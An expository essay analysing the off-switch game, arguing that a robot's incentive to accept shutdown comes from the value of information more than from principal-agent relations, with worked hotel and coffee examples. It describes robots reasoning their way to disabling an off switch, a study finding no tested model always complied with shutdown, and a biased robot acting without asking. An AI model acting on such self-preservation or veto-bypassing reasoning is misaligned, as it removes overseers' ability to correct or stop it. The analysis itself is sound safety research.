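# Is the off-switch game a result about agency or about the value of information?

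## The off-switch game and two explanations of its result

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a robot and a human who may want to turn it off. Four computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, built it to find out when the robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* appeared as a preprint (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) and then at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). Its main result is that if a robot aims at whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is, it can expect to achieve its aim better by letting the human decide whether to turn it off.

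The proof is short, but the kind of result it establishes is less clear. The set-up looks like a problem from the economics of delegation, where one party acts on another's behalf, but the reasoning looks like a much older piece of decision theory about the value of getting information before choosing.

### Why a fixed goal is a reason to avoid shutdown

In a radio address of 1951 Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Some people have since argued that no machine would resist this unless somebody had programmed it with an instinct for self-preservation, but Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that staying switched on is a step towards almost any other goal. Russell (2017) made the same point in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". On this view,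 a machine can have a reason to stay on without caring about its own survival.

Suppose designers give a robot one goal, delivering a cup of coffee, and score success at 10. There is a 5 per cent chance that someone will press the off switch on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If it can disable the switch without losing any points, its expected score is the full 10, so disabling is better however small the chance of interruption. The person might have an excellent reason to press the switch, such as a child in the path of scalding coffee, but the robot's calculation leaves that reason out because it treats the value of 10 as fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note an exception when the human never makes a mistake. She then never stops a good action, so the robot gains nothing by disabling the switch.

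The question also matters in practice. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that current models mostly stop when told to, but none of the seven tested complied in every scenario.

### The rules and the payoffs

The game has two players and lasts one round. The robot is considering a particular action. It moves first and has three options.

- It can act, which means going ahead without giving the human any chance to intervene. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
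- It can switch itself off.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action, waiting, and then carrying out whatever the human decides. The human either approves the action or switches the robot off.

Let U be the action's utility to the human, a number for how good or bad its outcome would be for her. Shutdown has a utility of zero. The choice of zero is arbitrary, because only differences between utilities matter. U is then positive if the action would leave her better off than shutdown would, and negative if it would leave her worse off.

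| Robot's move | If the human would switch it off | If the human would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human's opinion matters only if the robot defers, so it makes no difference in the lower two rows. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) why the robot gets to choose whether the human can turn it off. The aim was to measure the incentive to accept oversight, and for that the model has to include a way of escaping it.

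Each cell of the table holds one number because the robot's payoff is the human's payoff. Most games need two numbers because each player has their own payoff, and one player's gain is often the other's loss, as in chess or wage bargaining. Game theorists call the robot's situation a common-payoff game, in which the players want the same thing and differ only in what they know and what they can do. The robot has no competing interest, such as earning a wage or saving effort. But it is uncertain about U, because people cannot correctly write down everything they care about, and what the human has told it leaves some doubt. Hadfield-Menell uses the term assistance game for the wider family of models in which a human and an AI system share a goal that only the human knows at the start. The simplest version is called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and the off-switch game is an example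 of it.

Two more terms complete the description. The robot's prior belief, or prior, is a probability distribution over the possible values of U, and it represents the robot's information before the human responds. The expected utility of a move is the average of its possible utilities, with each one weighted by its probability:

E[f] = Σ p(ω) f(ω)

Here ω runs over the ways the world might be, p(ω) is the probability of each, and f(ω) is the utility of the move in that case. The robot picks the move with the highest expected utility. When the literature describes the robot as "believing" or "wanting" something, this need only mean that the robot has a probability distribution and a quantity to maximise.

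*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), a philosopher's critique of the result, works through an example of Russell's. Rob, a robot assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's prior is uniform over values of U from −40 to 60. Booking without asking therefore has an expected utility of 10, the midpoint, while doing nothing has a utility of 0, so Rob books if those are the only two options.

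Suppose Rob asks first instead. With probability 0.6 the hotel is good for Alice, by 30 on average, and she approves. With probability 0.4 it is bad for her, and she refuses, which yields 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. This is 8 more than booking outright, and the gain comes entirely from the cases where Alice refuses. In those cases booking would have made her worse off by 20 on average, so avoiding it adds 0.4 × 20 = 8.

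### Theorem 1

Alice in this example is what the model calls a rational human: she approves the action exactly when U is zero or more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the robot's incentive to defer, which is the expected utility of deferring minus that of the better of the other two moves:

Δ = E[defer] − max{E[U], 0}

Theorem 1 has two parts. Suppose the human is rational. Then

1. Δ ≥ 0, whatever the robot's prior;
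2. Δ > 0, if the prior gives some probability to U > 0 and some to U < 0.

A robot that faces a rational human never does worse by deferring. If it thinks the action could either help or harm, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives. For Rob and the hotel, Δ is 8.

The result does not depend on the robot being very unsure. Neth changes the example so that Rob's prior runs from −10 to 90, which makes Rob 90 per cent certain that Alice would like the hotel. Booking outright is now worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the incentive to defer shrinks to half a point but remains. The informal reasoning is the same in both cases. The human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so either way the robot gets the better outcome as measured by U, which is all it cares about.

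The theorem covers only a single decision and a human who makes no mistakes, and it assumes a robot that already maximises the human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee in a real system. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" a tool of analysis, and that building present-day systems as solutions to such games would not by itself do much about the most extreme risks from AI. The model can still isolate a reason for accepting shutdown, in a setting simple enough to see where the reason comes from.

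### An employer, an employee and hidden effort

An example shows why economics is relevant. A firm hires someone to sell its products by telephone from home. The employer wants many careful calls, but the employee would also like to take it easy. The employer cannot observe the calls and sees only monthly sales, which depend on both effort and luck. An employee on a fixed salary loses nothing by slacking. Paying only commission gives the employee a strong reason to work, but it also exposes them to the risk of earning less because of bad luck.

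Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (the employer) needs the agent (the employee) to act on the principal's behalf, and has to design incentives for the agent to do so. Bengt Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for his work on such contracts. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) identifies two difficulties: the parties' preferences differ, and the principal measures performance only imperfectly. His other examples of principal and agent are client and lawyer, and board and chief executive.

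The difficulties have to occur together. If the employer could see every call, the contract could require the calls. If the employee cared about the firm's interests as much as the employer does, it would do no harm that the effort was hidden. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper for the prize, explains that if an employee always acted in both parties' best interest, such incentives would be unnecessary and a fixed salary would be best.

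The word "agent" can mislead here because it has two meanings. In AI research, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, while in economics it is someone who acts for somebody else. The robot in the off-switch game is certainly an agent in the first sense, but whether the second sense explains any of its behaviour is a separate question.

### Two explanations of why the robot defers

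One explanation starts from the robot's relationship to the human. The robot acts for her, as an employee acts for a firm. Its designers cannot foresee every situation or spell out all of her wishes in advance, so they face the same problem as an employer, who needs a delegate to do the right thing in situations the instructions don't cover. They solve this by giving the robot an objective that gives it an incentive to accept oversight. On this account, Theorem 1 is a result about agency because it describes an arrangement between principal and agent that makes the agent willing to submit to the principal's veto.

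The other explanation needs no relationship of that kind. A cook who is unsure whether the milk has turned can sniff it before pouring. If sniffing is free and the cook will act sensibly on the result, sniffing first cannot be worse on average than deciding now, and it is better whenever the smell might change the decision. The milk is only a source of information, not the cook's principal. Decision theorists call the expected gain from learning something before choosing the "value of information". In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under stated assumptions, free information never lowers expected utility. On this second account, the robot learns from the human's reply whether U is positive or negative, just as the cook learns from the smell whether the milk has turned, and Δ measures the value of that information.

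Both explanations appear in the paper. In the introduction, and again just before Theorem 1, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information. They add that the human's decision in a sense informs the robot about the sign of U. In the related work section, they draw on economics to compare the human to a company and the robot to an employee. They immediately note that their model contains no inherent conflict of interest between the two, and they draw the parallel with contracts that cannot cover every eventuality.

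Other statements from the same group seem to fit the information explanation better. On the slide that gives the theorem, Russell writes "cf non-negative value of information" and does not mention contracts. Filan asked Hadfield-Menell when a robot has an incentive to accept oversight, and he cited the robot's uncertainty about how to evaluate its actions, combined with its knowledge that the person's behaviour reveals something about that. In his account, what matters is that the human tends to press the switch when the action is worse than shutdown. The paper contrasts this with a bolt of lightning, which would also stop the robot but whose timing is unrelated to U. Still, how researchers describe their own result is weak evidence about which of its assumptions produce it. The group's summary of the finding attributes deference to the robot's uncertainty about another actor's preferences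 and to that actor's skill in choosing by them. This can support either explanation, because it includes another actor as well as the uncertainty and skill that make that actor's choices informative.

The two accounts can both be true as descriptions, since a robot can work for someone and also learn from her. They disagree about what produces the deference, and that depends first on what the proof assumes. A principal-agent problem needs diverging interests, some action or knowledge that one side can hide, and incentives that the principal sets. If the proof of Theorem 1 uses any of these, the agency explanation has some support in the mathematics. If the proof needs only an uncertain prior, a reply that tracks U, and the freedom to wait for that reply without penalty, then the theorem would still hold with the human replaced by a gauge that shows the sign of U.

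The two accounts also give different reasons for deference to end. If the robot defers to get information, it should stop once the human has nothing left to tell it or her replies become too unreliable to be useful. If it defers because of its relationship with her, deference should depend on whether their interests still coincide and whether the incentives still bind. The rules of the game pose a problem for the information account, because a robot that defers must carry out the human's answer, whereas someone who consults a source of information is free to ignore it.

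Which field deserves credit for the result depends on how these points are resolved. Principal-agent economics may have supplied the theorem, or it may have supplied only the model of a delegate and an overseer that four computer scientists used to pose their question, while decision theory supplied the answer.

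## Deriving the off-switch result from the value of information

Theorem 1 follows from Good's theorem, as it should if the robot defers in order to get information. The derivation takes only a few lines once the robot's choice is written in the form Good's theorem covers.

### Good's theorem and its proof

Good's theorem compares making a decision now with making the same decision after an observation. The observation must be free, meaning that it changes nothing except the decision-maker's beliefs. The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and revises beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule that replaces the probability of each possibility with its probability given the observation.

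Let f stand for any of the available options and e for any possible result of the observation, where exactly one result will occur. E[f | e] is the expected utility of f given the result e. The two ways of deciding then have these values:

Choosing now: max E[f]

Observing first: Σ p(e) max E[f | e]

Here max picks the best option f, and Σ sums over the possible results e. Good's theorem is that the second value is never lower than the first.

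To prove it, let f\* be the option that looks best now. Whatever the result e, the person could still choose f\* after seeing it, so the best option at that point is at least as good as f\*:

max E[f | e] ≥ E[f\* | e]

We multiply both sides by p(e) and sum over all the results. The left side becomes the value of observing first. The right side becomes Σ p(e) E[f\* | e], which equals E[f\*] because averaging within each result and then across the results is the same as averaging over everything. E[f\*] is the value of choosing now, which completes the proof.

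In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow illustrate the proof with taxes. Suppose a government wants to maximise total income after tax and can impose either one regime on the whole country or a different one in each state. Choosing the best regime for each state cannot produce a lower total than the best national regime, because each state's income is at least as high as it would be under the national regime. The states correspond to the possible results of the observation, and the tax regimes to the options.

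The two values are equal if one option is among the best after every possible result. The person could then choose that option in advance, so the observation would be worth nothing. If there is no such option, observing first is strictly better.

### Earlier versions of the theorem

Good published his proof in a three-page note answering a question that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957. Ayer imagined betting on a horse called Eclipse, which has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will be riding, and another given much more evidence. He was criticising the view that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence. On that view both probabilities are correct, and it is hard to explain why a gambler should prefer to bet on the better-informed one. Good gave a practical reason, which is that acting on more evidence has at least as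 high an expected utility as acting on less.

The question and the answer were older than that. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the question in a 1914 work by C. D. Broad and a 1921 work by John Maynard Keynes, who called it "highly perplexing". Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, sketched an answer in the 1920s in two manuscript pages that Brian Skyrms came across in the Cambridge archives in 1986.

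In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms describes Ramsey's argument. It uses a graph of the expected utility of the best available act against the probability of some uncertain proposition, such as that it will rain. Ramsey argued that this curve bends upwards everywhere, like a hanging chain. If somebody whose probability of rain is p looks at a barometer, that probability will move either up to r or down to s, but on average it will still be p. The average expected utility after looking is therefore the height at p of the straight line joining the points on the curve at r and s. That line is above the curve at p, and the vertical gap between the two is the expected gain from looking.

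In Ramsey's version, a barometer reading is worth something even if it shifts the probability of rain only slightly, because the person can adjust the act continuously to match a small change in belief. With a short list of options, as in the off-switch game, the graph of the best option's expected payoff against probability consists of straight segments joined at corners, so information that doesn't change the choice is worth nothing.

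Ramsey died in 1930 without publishing the note. The following year Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw who had recently visited Cambridge, published her own argument about a series of bets. Torsell explains it with coins of different colours. Suppose, for example, that 40 per cent of the coins in a bag are red and land heads 80 per cent of the time, while the rest are blue and land heads 30 per cent of the time. A coin drawn at random has an even chance of heads, so a £1 bet at even odds has an expected profit of zero. A gambler who can see the colour first will bet on heads for a red coin, with an expected profit of 60p, and on tails for a blue one, with an expected profit of 40p. The average is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48p a bet. Hosiasson's proof covered only this kind of repeated betting, and it included assumptions about how often different cases occur that Torsell considers unnecessary.

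Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked the more general question of when one experiment is better than another for every decision. Following earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another if a statistician can achieve with it any expected losses achievable with the other. This is equivalent to a condition on curves like Ramsey's, namely that the more informative experiment gives at least as high an average for every continuous, upward-bending function of the resulting probabilities. An experiment that reveals nothing ranks lowest, since a statistician can always ignore a result. Good's inequality compares that experiment with any other.

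L. J. Savage proved a version of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954, and Neth also lists Ronald Howard's 1966 work as a similar result. Good's note cited two earlier treatments, one by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and one by Dennis Lindley, but not Ramsey's, which remained unpublished until 1990. The decision-makers in these works are gamblers, statisticians and, in one of Hosiasson's examples, a photographer wondering about Sunday's weather. None of them acts on behalf of someone else, and the horses, coins and weather they want to know about have no authority over them.

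### Theorem 1 as a special case

Good's theorem can be applied to the off-switch game by treating the value of U as the unknown state of the world. The robot can immediately act, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. The observation is the human's reply, which is either approval or refusal.

We can treat U as a state of the world in Good's theorem, which is about uncertain facts, because the human's utility is a fact about her that the robot doesn't know. Rob in the hotel example likewise doesn't know whether Alice would enjoy the hotel. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about one's own values, and it offers a new theorem for values because Good's does not cover them. The robot's own objective is already fixed as maximising the human's utility, so Good's theorem applies without extension.

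After a rational human approves, the robot knows that acting is at least as good as switching off, and after she refuses it knows that switching off is better. In the game the robot has to carry out her answer instead of choosing for itself, but with a rational human this makes no difference, because she picks the option that the robot would have picked. Deferring therefore pays U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is E[max(U, 0)]. The best immediate choice is worth max(E[U], 0), and the incentive to defer is the difference:

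Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the value of learning the sign of U before choosing between acting and switching off. It cannot be negative, by Good's theorem, and this is the first part of Theorem 1.

The second part says when Δ is strictly positive, and for this it helps to separate the good cases from the bad ones. Let G be the average contribution of the cases in which the action would help, and L the average size of the harm in the cases in which it would hurt:

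G = Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]

L = Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

Acting without asking collects the gains and suffers the harms, so E[U] = G − L. Deferring to a rational human collects the gains and avoids the harms, so it is worth G. Compared with acting, deferring is better by G − (G − L) = L. Compared with switching off, it is better by G − 0 = G. Since Δ measures the advantage over whichever alternative is better, it is the smaller of the two:

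Δ = min(G, L)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this expression in their proof. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, G and L are both positive, and so is Δ. If the robot is sure that the action cannot hurt, L is zero, and asking first gains nothing over going ahead. If it is sure that the action cannot help, G is zero, and asking first gains nothing over switching off.

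The table puts the hotel example, where U is uniform from −40 to 60, in the form of Good's theorem, with one row for each possible reply.

| Alice's reply | Probability | Average U given that reply | Better option | Contribution if Rob asks first | Contribution if Rob books anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | 0.6 | 30 | Book | 18 | 18 |
| Refuses | 0.4 | −20 | Do nothing | 0 | −8 |
| Total | | | | 18 | 10 |

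In the notation above, G is 18 and L is 8, so Δ is 8. The same reasoning gives a formula for any uniform prior that runs from −a to b, provided that b is at least as large as a. The probability of harm is a/(a + b) and the average harm is a/2, so

Δ = a² / (2(a + b))

The incentive is 1600/200 = 8 when a = 40 and b = 60, and 100/200 = 0.5 under Rob's more confident prior, where a = 10 and b = 90. The range is 100 wide in both cases, so cutting the worst possible outcome to a quarter cuts the incentive to a sixteenth, because the harm becomes both less likely and less severe.

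Alice's yes or no is worth as much to Rob as an exact statement of U would be. If Alice told Rob that the hotel was worth 37 to her, Rob would book it, just as if she had only said yes. With two immediate options, one of which always has utility zero, only the sign of U can affect the choice. When the human is rational, Δ equals what decision analysts call the expected value of perfect information, which is the gain from learning the truth outright.

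This makes the off-switch result stronger in one respect than Good's theorem in general. As Ahmed and Salow point out, listening to a racing tip is better only on average, because the tip might be wrong and lead to a losing bet. But a rational human's reply is never wrong, so a robot that defers gets max(U, 0), which is at least as high as both U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, the robot never ends up worse off than if it had acted or switched itself off.

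### The incentive under a normal belief

A uniform prior has sharp limits, which few real beliefs do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly illustrate the game with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The mean is the robot's best estimate of U, and the standard deviation measures how uncertain that estimate is. With a rational human, the incentive to defer is

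Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

φ(x) is the height at x of the standard normal curve, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It equals e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), which is about 0.40 at x = 0 and decreases on both sides. Φ(x) is the area under that curve to the left of x, which is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. |μ| is the absolute value of μ.

The formula comes from averaging U over the cases where it is positive. Write U as μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. U is then positive when Z is greater than −μ/σ, which has probability Φ(μ/σ). The μ part contributes μ times that probability. The σZ part contributes σ times the integral of zφ(z) from −μ/σ upwards, and this integral equals φ(μ/σ). Adding the two parts gives

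E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

If μ is positive, the best immediate choice is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ and using 1 − Φ(x) = Φ(−x) gives the formula for Δ. If μ is negative, the best immediate choice is to switch off, which is worth 0, so the formula follows without subtraction.

The human overrules the robot's best guess with probability Φ(−|μ|/σ). Overruling means stopping an action the robot would have taken when μ is positive, and approving one it would have dropped when μ is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a broader formula, their Theorem 2, which also covers humans who make mistakes and reduces to the one above as the mistakes disappear. They interpret the subtracted term as the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it just as often but at random. The other term is what the robot gains because she does not overrule it at random.

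Suppose Rob's belief were normal instead of uniform, with the same mean of 10 and standard deviation of about 28.9. Alice would then refuse the hotel with a probability of about 0.36. If her refusals were random, Rob would lose about 0.36 × 10 = 3.6 on average. The first term is about 10.8, so the incentive to defer is about 10.8 − 3.6 = 7.2. This is slightly below the 8 of the uniform case, so the shape of the belief matters as well as its mean and spread.

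The next table gives the incentive for several other normal beliefs.

| Standard deviation σ | Mean 0 | Mean 10 or −10 | Mean 30 or −30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.99 | 0.04 | less than 0.01 |
| 10 | 3.99 | 0.83 | less than 0.01 |
| 20 | 7.98 | 3.96 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 15.96 | 11.45 | 5.25 |

The incentive grows down each column, as the robot becomes less certain, and shrinks along each row, as its best estimate moves away from zero. It is the same for positive and negative means of the same size. For a given standard deviation, the incentive is largest, at about 0.4σ, when the robot has no idea whether acting or switching off is better. It never reaches zero, because a normal distribution always leaves some probability on both sides of zero, but when the action has an expected utility of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, the incentive is only about 0.004.

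### Why uncertainty about reward usually drops out

Little of this mathematics was new in 2016. Neth notes that the value of information was already part of AI research, and Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig has a section on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought they needed to state that the same reasoning applies to a robot's uncertainty about its own objective, because much of the work in their field had left out such uncertainty, with good reason.

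Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, in which the system moves through a series of states, its actions affect which state comes next, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. If the designers are unsure which reward function is right, they can give the system a probability for each candidate. The system will then behave as it would if its only reward function were the probability-weighted average of the candidates. This is because a plan's expected total reward is a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities, so each plan has the same expected total in both cases, and the best plan is the same too.

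In the hotel example, if Rob can only book or do nothing, the uncertain prior leads to the same choice and the same expected utility as certainty that U is 10. So a designer would seem to gain nothing by making Rob uncertain about Alice's wishes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this argument depends on the system being unable to learn any more about its reward. Once Rob can ask Alice, the two versions of Rob value asking differently. If Rob is certain that U is 10, asking is worth 10, the same as booking, because Rob is also certain that Alice will agree. For the uncertain Rob, asking is worth 18. The values differ because averaging U before taking a maximum can give a different result from averaging afterwards, whereas the order makes no difference for a weighted sum. The average of max(U, 0) over Rob's prior is 18, while the maximum of the average and zero is 10.

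An off switch creates such an opportunity to learn, provided that the robot treats a press as evidence that its estimate of U was wrong. Nate Soares and colleagues took a different approach in a 2015 paper on corrigibility, their term for a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. They tried to adjust a given utility function so that the robot would accept being switched off but otherwise behave the same. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best this approach achieved was a robot with no reason either to disable the switch or to preserve it. Under the second part of Theorem 1, the robot does have a reason to preserve the switch.

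But uncertainty about U is not enough to produce that reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human whose choice is random and unconnected with U, which effectively makes her part of the robot's environment. If she approves with a fixed probability p, deferring is worth p × E[U], which can never exceed the better of acting and switching off. Suppose Alice approved 60 per cent of the time whether or not she would like the hotel. Rob would be just as unsure about her wishes as before, and would hear yes just as often. But asking would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, so Rob would do better to book the room without asking.

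## What happens when the agency parts are removed or added

When approvals were random, Rob had no reason to ask Alice, even though Rob was still working for her. The information explanation also implies that if something other than Alice could show whether U is positive, Rob should have as much reason to wait for it as for her answer.

### Replacing the human

Suppose Alice is asleep and a gauge takes her place. The gauge measures the sign of U. It lets the booking go through if the hotel would be good for her and cancels it if the hotel would be bad. Rob can book immediately, do nothing, or wait for the gauge. Waiting is worth 18, as it was with Alice, and the incentive to wait is still 8.

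Although U measures Alice's welfare in this example, the same numbers could describe a decision that doesn't involve her, such as a farmer's choice about whether to drill a well. If the well's value to the farmer is uniform from −40 to 60, drilling without a survey is worth 10 on average. Waiting for a free survey that shows whether the well is worth drilling raises the average to 18. The farmer isn't acting for anyone, and the survey has no authority over the farmer.

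A formula in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers all these cases. The value of deferring depends on how likely the action is to be good or bad, how good or bad it would be on average, and how often the human makes the right choice in each case. Let q₊ be the probability of approval when U is positive and q₋ the probability of approval when U is negative. For the hotel, deferring is worth

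0.6 × 30 × q₊ − 0.4 × 20 × q₋ = 18q₊ − 8q₋

A rational human and a perfect gauge both have q₊ = 1 and q₋ = 0, which gives 18. A switch that fires at random has q₊ = q₋, so waiting for it gives Rob a weighted average of the payoffs from acting and being off, which is never more than the better of the two. Real people make mistakes that depend partly on U, so their approval rates usually fall between these cases.

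When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the human as part of the environment, they also make her reply random. The gauge separates these two changes because it is an ordinary part of the environment, like a thermometer, but its reading depends on U. Rob has a reason to wait only if the reply depends on U, but the reply doesn't have to be anybody's choice.

### Looking for the parts of a principal-agent model

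*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss who hires a subordinate to look for promising projects. The model has the usual parts of an economic principal-agent problem, so it is useful to compare with the off-switch game.

| Part | Boss and subordinate | Off-switch game |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging interests | The subordinate's favourite project may not be the boss's favourite | Both players receive the same payoff |
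| Hidden effort | The subordinate privately decides how hard to look | The robot has no effort to choose or hide |
| Wage or contract | The boss offers a contract that sets out who will decide, and pays a wage | The human pays nothing and offers no terms |
| Participation condition | The subordinate must do at least as well as by refusing the job | The robot cannot refuse the job |

The off-switch game has none of these parts. One of them, the participation condition, affects which decisions a boss leaves to employees. Aghion and Tirole mention clothing and hairstyles, which matter a lot to the employee and often little to the firm. Leaving such choices to employees makes the job more attractive, so the firm can pay a lower wage. Rob has no personal stake in such choices and no other job offers, and the proof of Theorem 1 doesn't depend on keeping him willing to work.

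The off-switch game has private information, as many principal-agent models do, but in those models the agent typically holds it. For example, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe an agent who knows more than the principal about what an action will cost. In the off-switch game, the human knows U and the robot doesn't. She also has no reason to mislead the robot, because they share the same goal.

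A defender of the agency explanation could reply that the robot's objective is its contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do treat a reward function as the counterpart of a contract. They also discuss what economists call selling the firm to the agent, in which the agent pays the principal a fixed sum and keeps all the returns. If the agent doesn't mind risk and can afford the price, this removes the conflict, because the agent gains from whatever makes the firm more valuable. They compare this arrangement to giving a robot the true human utility function.

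On this reading, the off-switch game starts after a contract has solved the incentive problem. This doesn't explain why the robot defers, though it may be a good description of what the designers did. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) considers a less drastic contract, in which each employee receives a fixed salary plus a share of the organisation's payoff. If Rob received a tenth of U, asking would be worth 1.8 to Rob and booking would be worth 1. A fixed salary would raise both values by the same amount, so the difference would still be 0.8, which is a tenth of the value of the information. If Rob had the same stake in U but no way of learning about U, Rob would have no reason to wait.

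### Adding a conflict of interest

Adding one term to Rob's payoff in the hotel example illustrates the effect of a conflict of interest. Suppose the hotel pays Rob a commission of b for each booking. Rob then receives U + b if the booking goes ahead and 0 otherwise. Alice still receives U, and still approves exactly when U is zero or more. A negative b could represent the effort of making the booking.

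For an AI system, b would more plausibly come from an error in its objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. It scored highly by going round in circles and never finishing the race. They argue that once a system runs on a reward function that differs from what people want, a conflict of interest can arise even though the designers never intended one.

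Rob's three options now have these values:

Booking: 10 + b

Doing nothing: 0

Asking: 18 + 0.6b

Rob always receives the commission, b, if Rob books without asking, but only 60 per cent of the time if Rob asks, because Alice refuses in the other 40 per cent of cases. Rob prefers to ask when b is between −30 and 20, to book without asking when b is above 20, and to do nothing when b is below −30.

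| b | Booking | Doing nothing | Asking | Incentive to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −30 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| −30 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 24 | 4 |
| 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 40 | 50 | 0 | 42 | −8 |

The limits come from what Rob learns from Alice's answer. If Alice refuses, Rob learns that the hotel would be bad for her, by 20 on average. Rob then prefers not to book if the commission is less than 20. If the commission is more than 20, Rob would still rather book, so Alice's answer is useless to Rob and having to obey it leaves Rob worse off. If Alice approves, Rob learns that the hotel would be good for her, by 30 on average, which isn't enough to outweigh a cost of more than 30.

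The range depends on how uncertain Rob is. Under the more confident prior, which runs from −10 to 90, the bookings Alice would refuse do an average harm of 5, so Rob books without asking if the commission is more than 5.

The incentive peaks at b = −10 rather than at zero. At that value, booking is worth nothing to Rob on average, the same as doing nothing, so Rob has no reason to prefer either and gains most from finding out which is better. A small conflict of interest can therefore strengthen the incentive to defer if it cancels the robot's initial leaning towards acting.

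But conflict cannot create an incentive to ask without uncertainty. If Rob is certain that U is 10, asking and booking are both worth 10 + b, so he gains nothing by asking, whatever the value of b. So in the hotel example, all of the gain from deferring comes from information, and the conflict of interest determines how much of it Rob can use.

Deference could also come from incentives, but the off-switch game would need an added part, such as a penalty for acting without asking. With a commission of 40, booking without asking leaves Rob 8 better off than asking. Alice could reverse this by charging Rob a penalty of more than 8, provided she could detect such bookings. If Rob were certain that U was 10, any penalty would be enough, even though Rob would learn nothing by asking. This deference would fit the agency explanation, because a principal would have produced it by changing an agent's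 incentives.

### Economic models of delegation

Economists have built many models of delegation and communication between parties who want different things. The best known model of communication is in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something a receiver needs to know, and sends a message that has no direct effect on either party's payoff. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both.

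*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents a simple version, which we can illustrate with a budget. A branch manager knows the right amount to spend on advertising. Head office knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1 million. Head office wants to spend the right amount, and its loss is the square of the error. The manager always wants to spend £0.1 million more than the right amount.

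Head office can't simply ask for the figure and spend it, because the manager would add 0.1. If head office knew this and subtracted 0.1, the manager would have a reason to add more. Only a vague report can be credible. With these numbers, the most the manager can credibly report is whether the right amount is below or above 0.3. Head office then spends the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 after a low report and 0.65 after a high one. A manager whose right amount is exactly 0.3 would like to spend 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, and so is indifferent between the reports. If the right amount is lower, the manager prefers to report "low", and if it is higher, "high", so the manager has no reason to lie. A larger bias would allow less communication, and a small enough one would allow reports with more categories.

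If the sender and the receiver have the same preferences, the sender can reveal everything. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the comparison direct by treating the human as the sender and the robot as the receiver. Alice's yes or no also divides the possible values of U into two ranges, but she has nothing to hide. Her answer is coarse only because Rob needs no more detail.

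Head office could instead let the manager decide. Holmström began the formal study of this arrangement in 1984, with a model in which the principal chooses a set of permitted decisions and the agent picks one. If the manager can spend any amount, the error is always 0.1. Head office can do slightly better by capping spending at 0.9, which reduces overspending when the right amount is high.

| Arrangement | Average squared error |
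|---|---|
| Head office decides without asking | 0.083 |
| Head office decides after a report | 0.031 |
| The manager decides freely | 0.010 |
| The manager decides, with a cap of 0.9 | 0.0087 |

Here, letting a biased expert decide is better than asking for the expert's advice, because the advice loses so much information. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that this holds more generally, as long as the conflict isn't too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. But *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds that communication can be better than delegation when it passes through an intermediary, such as when a minister hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias.

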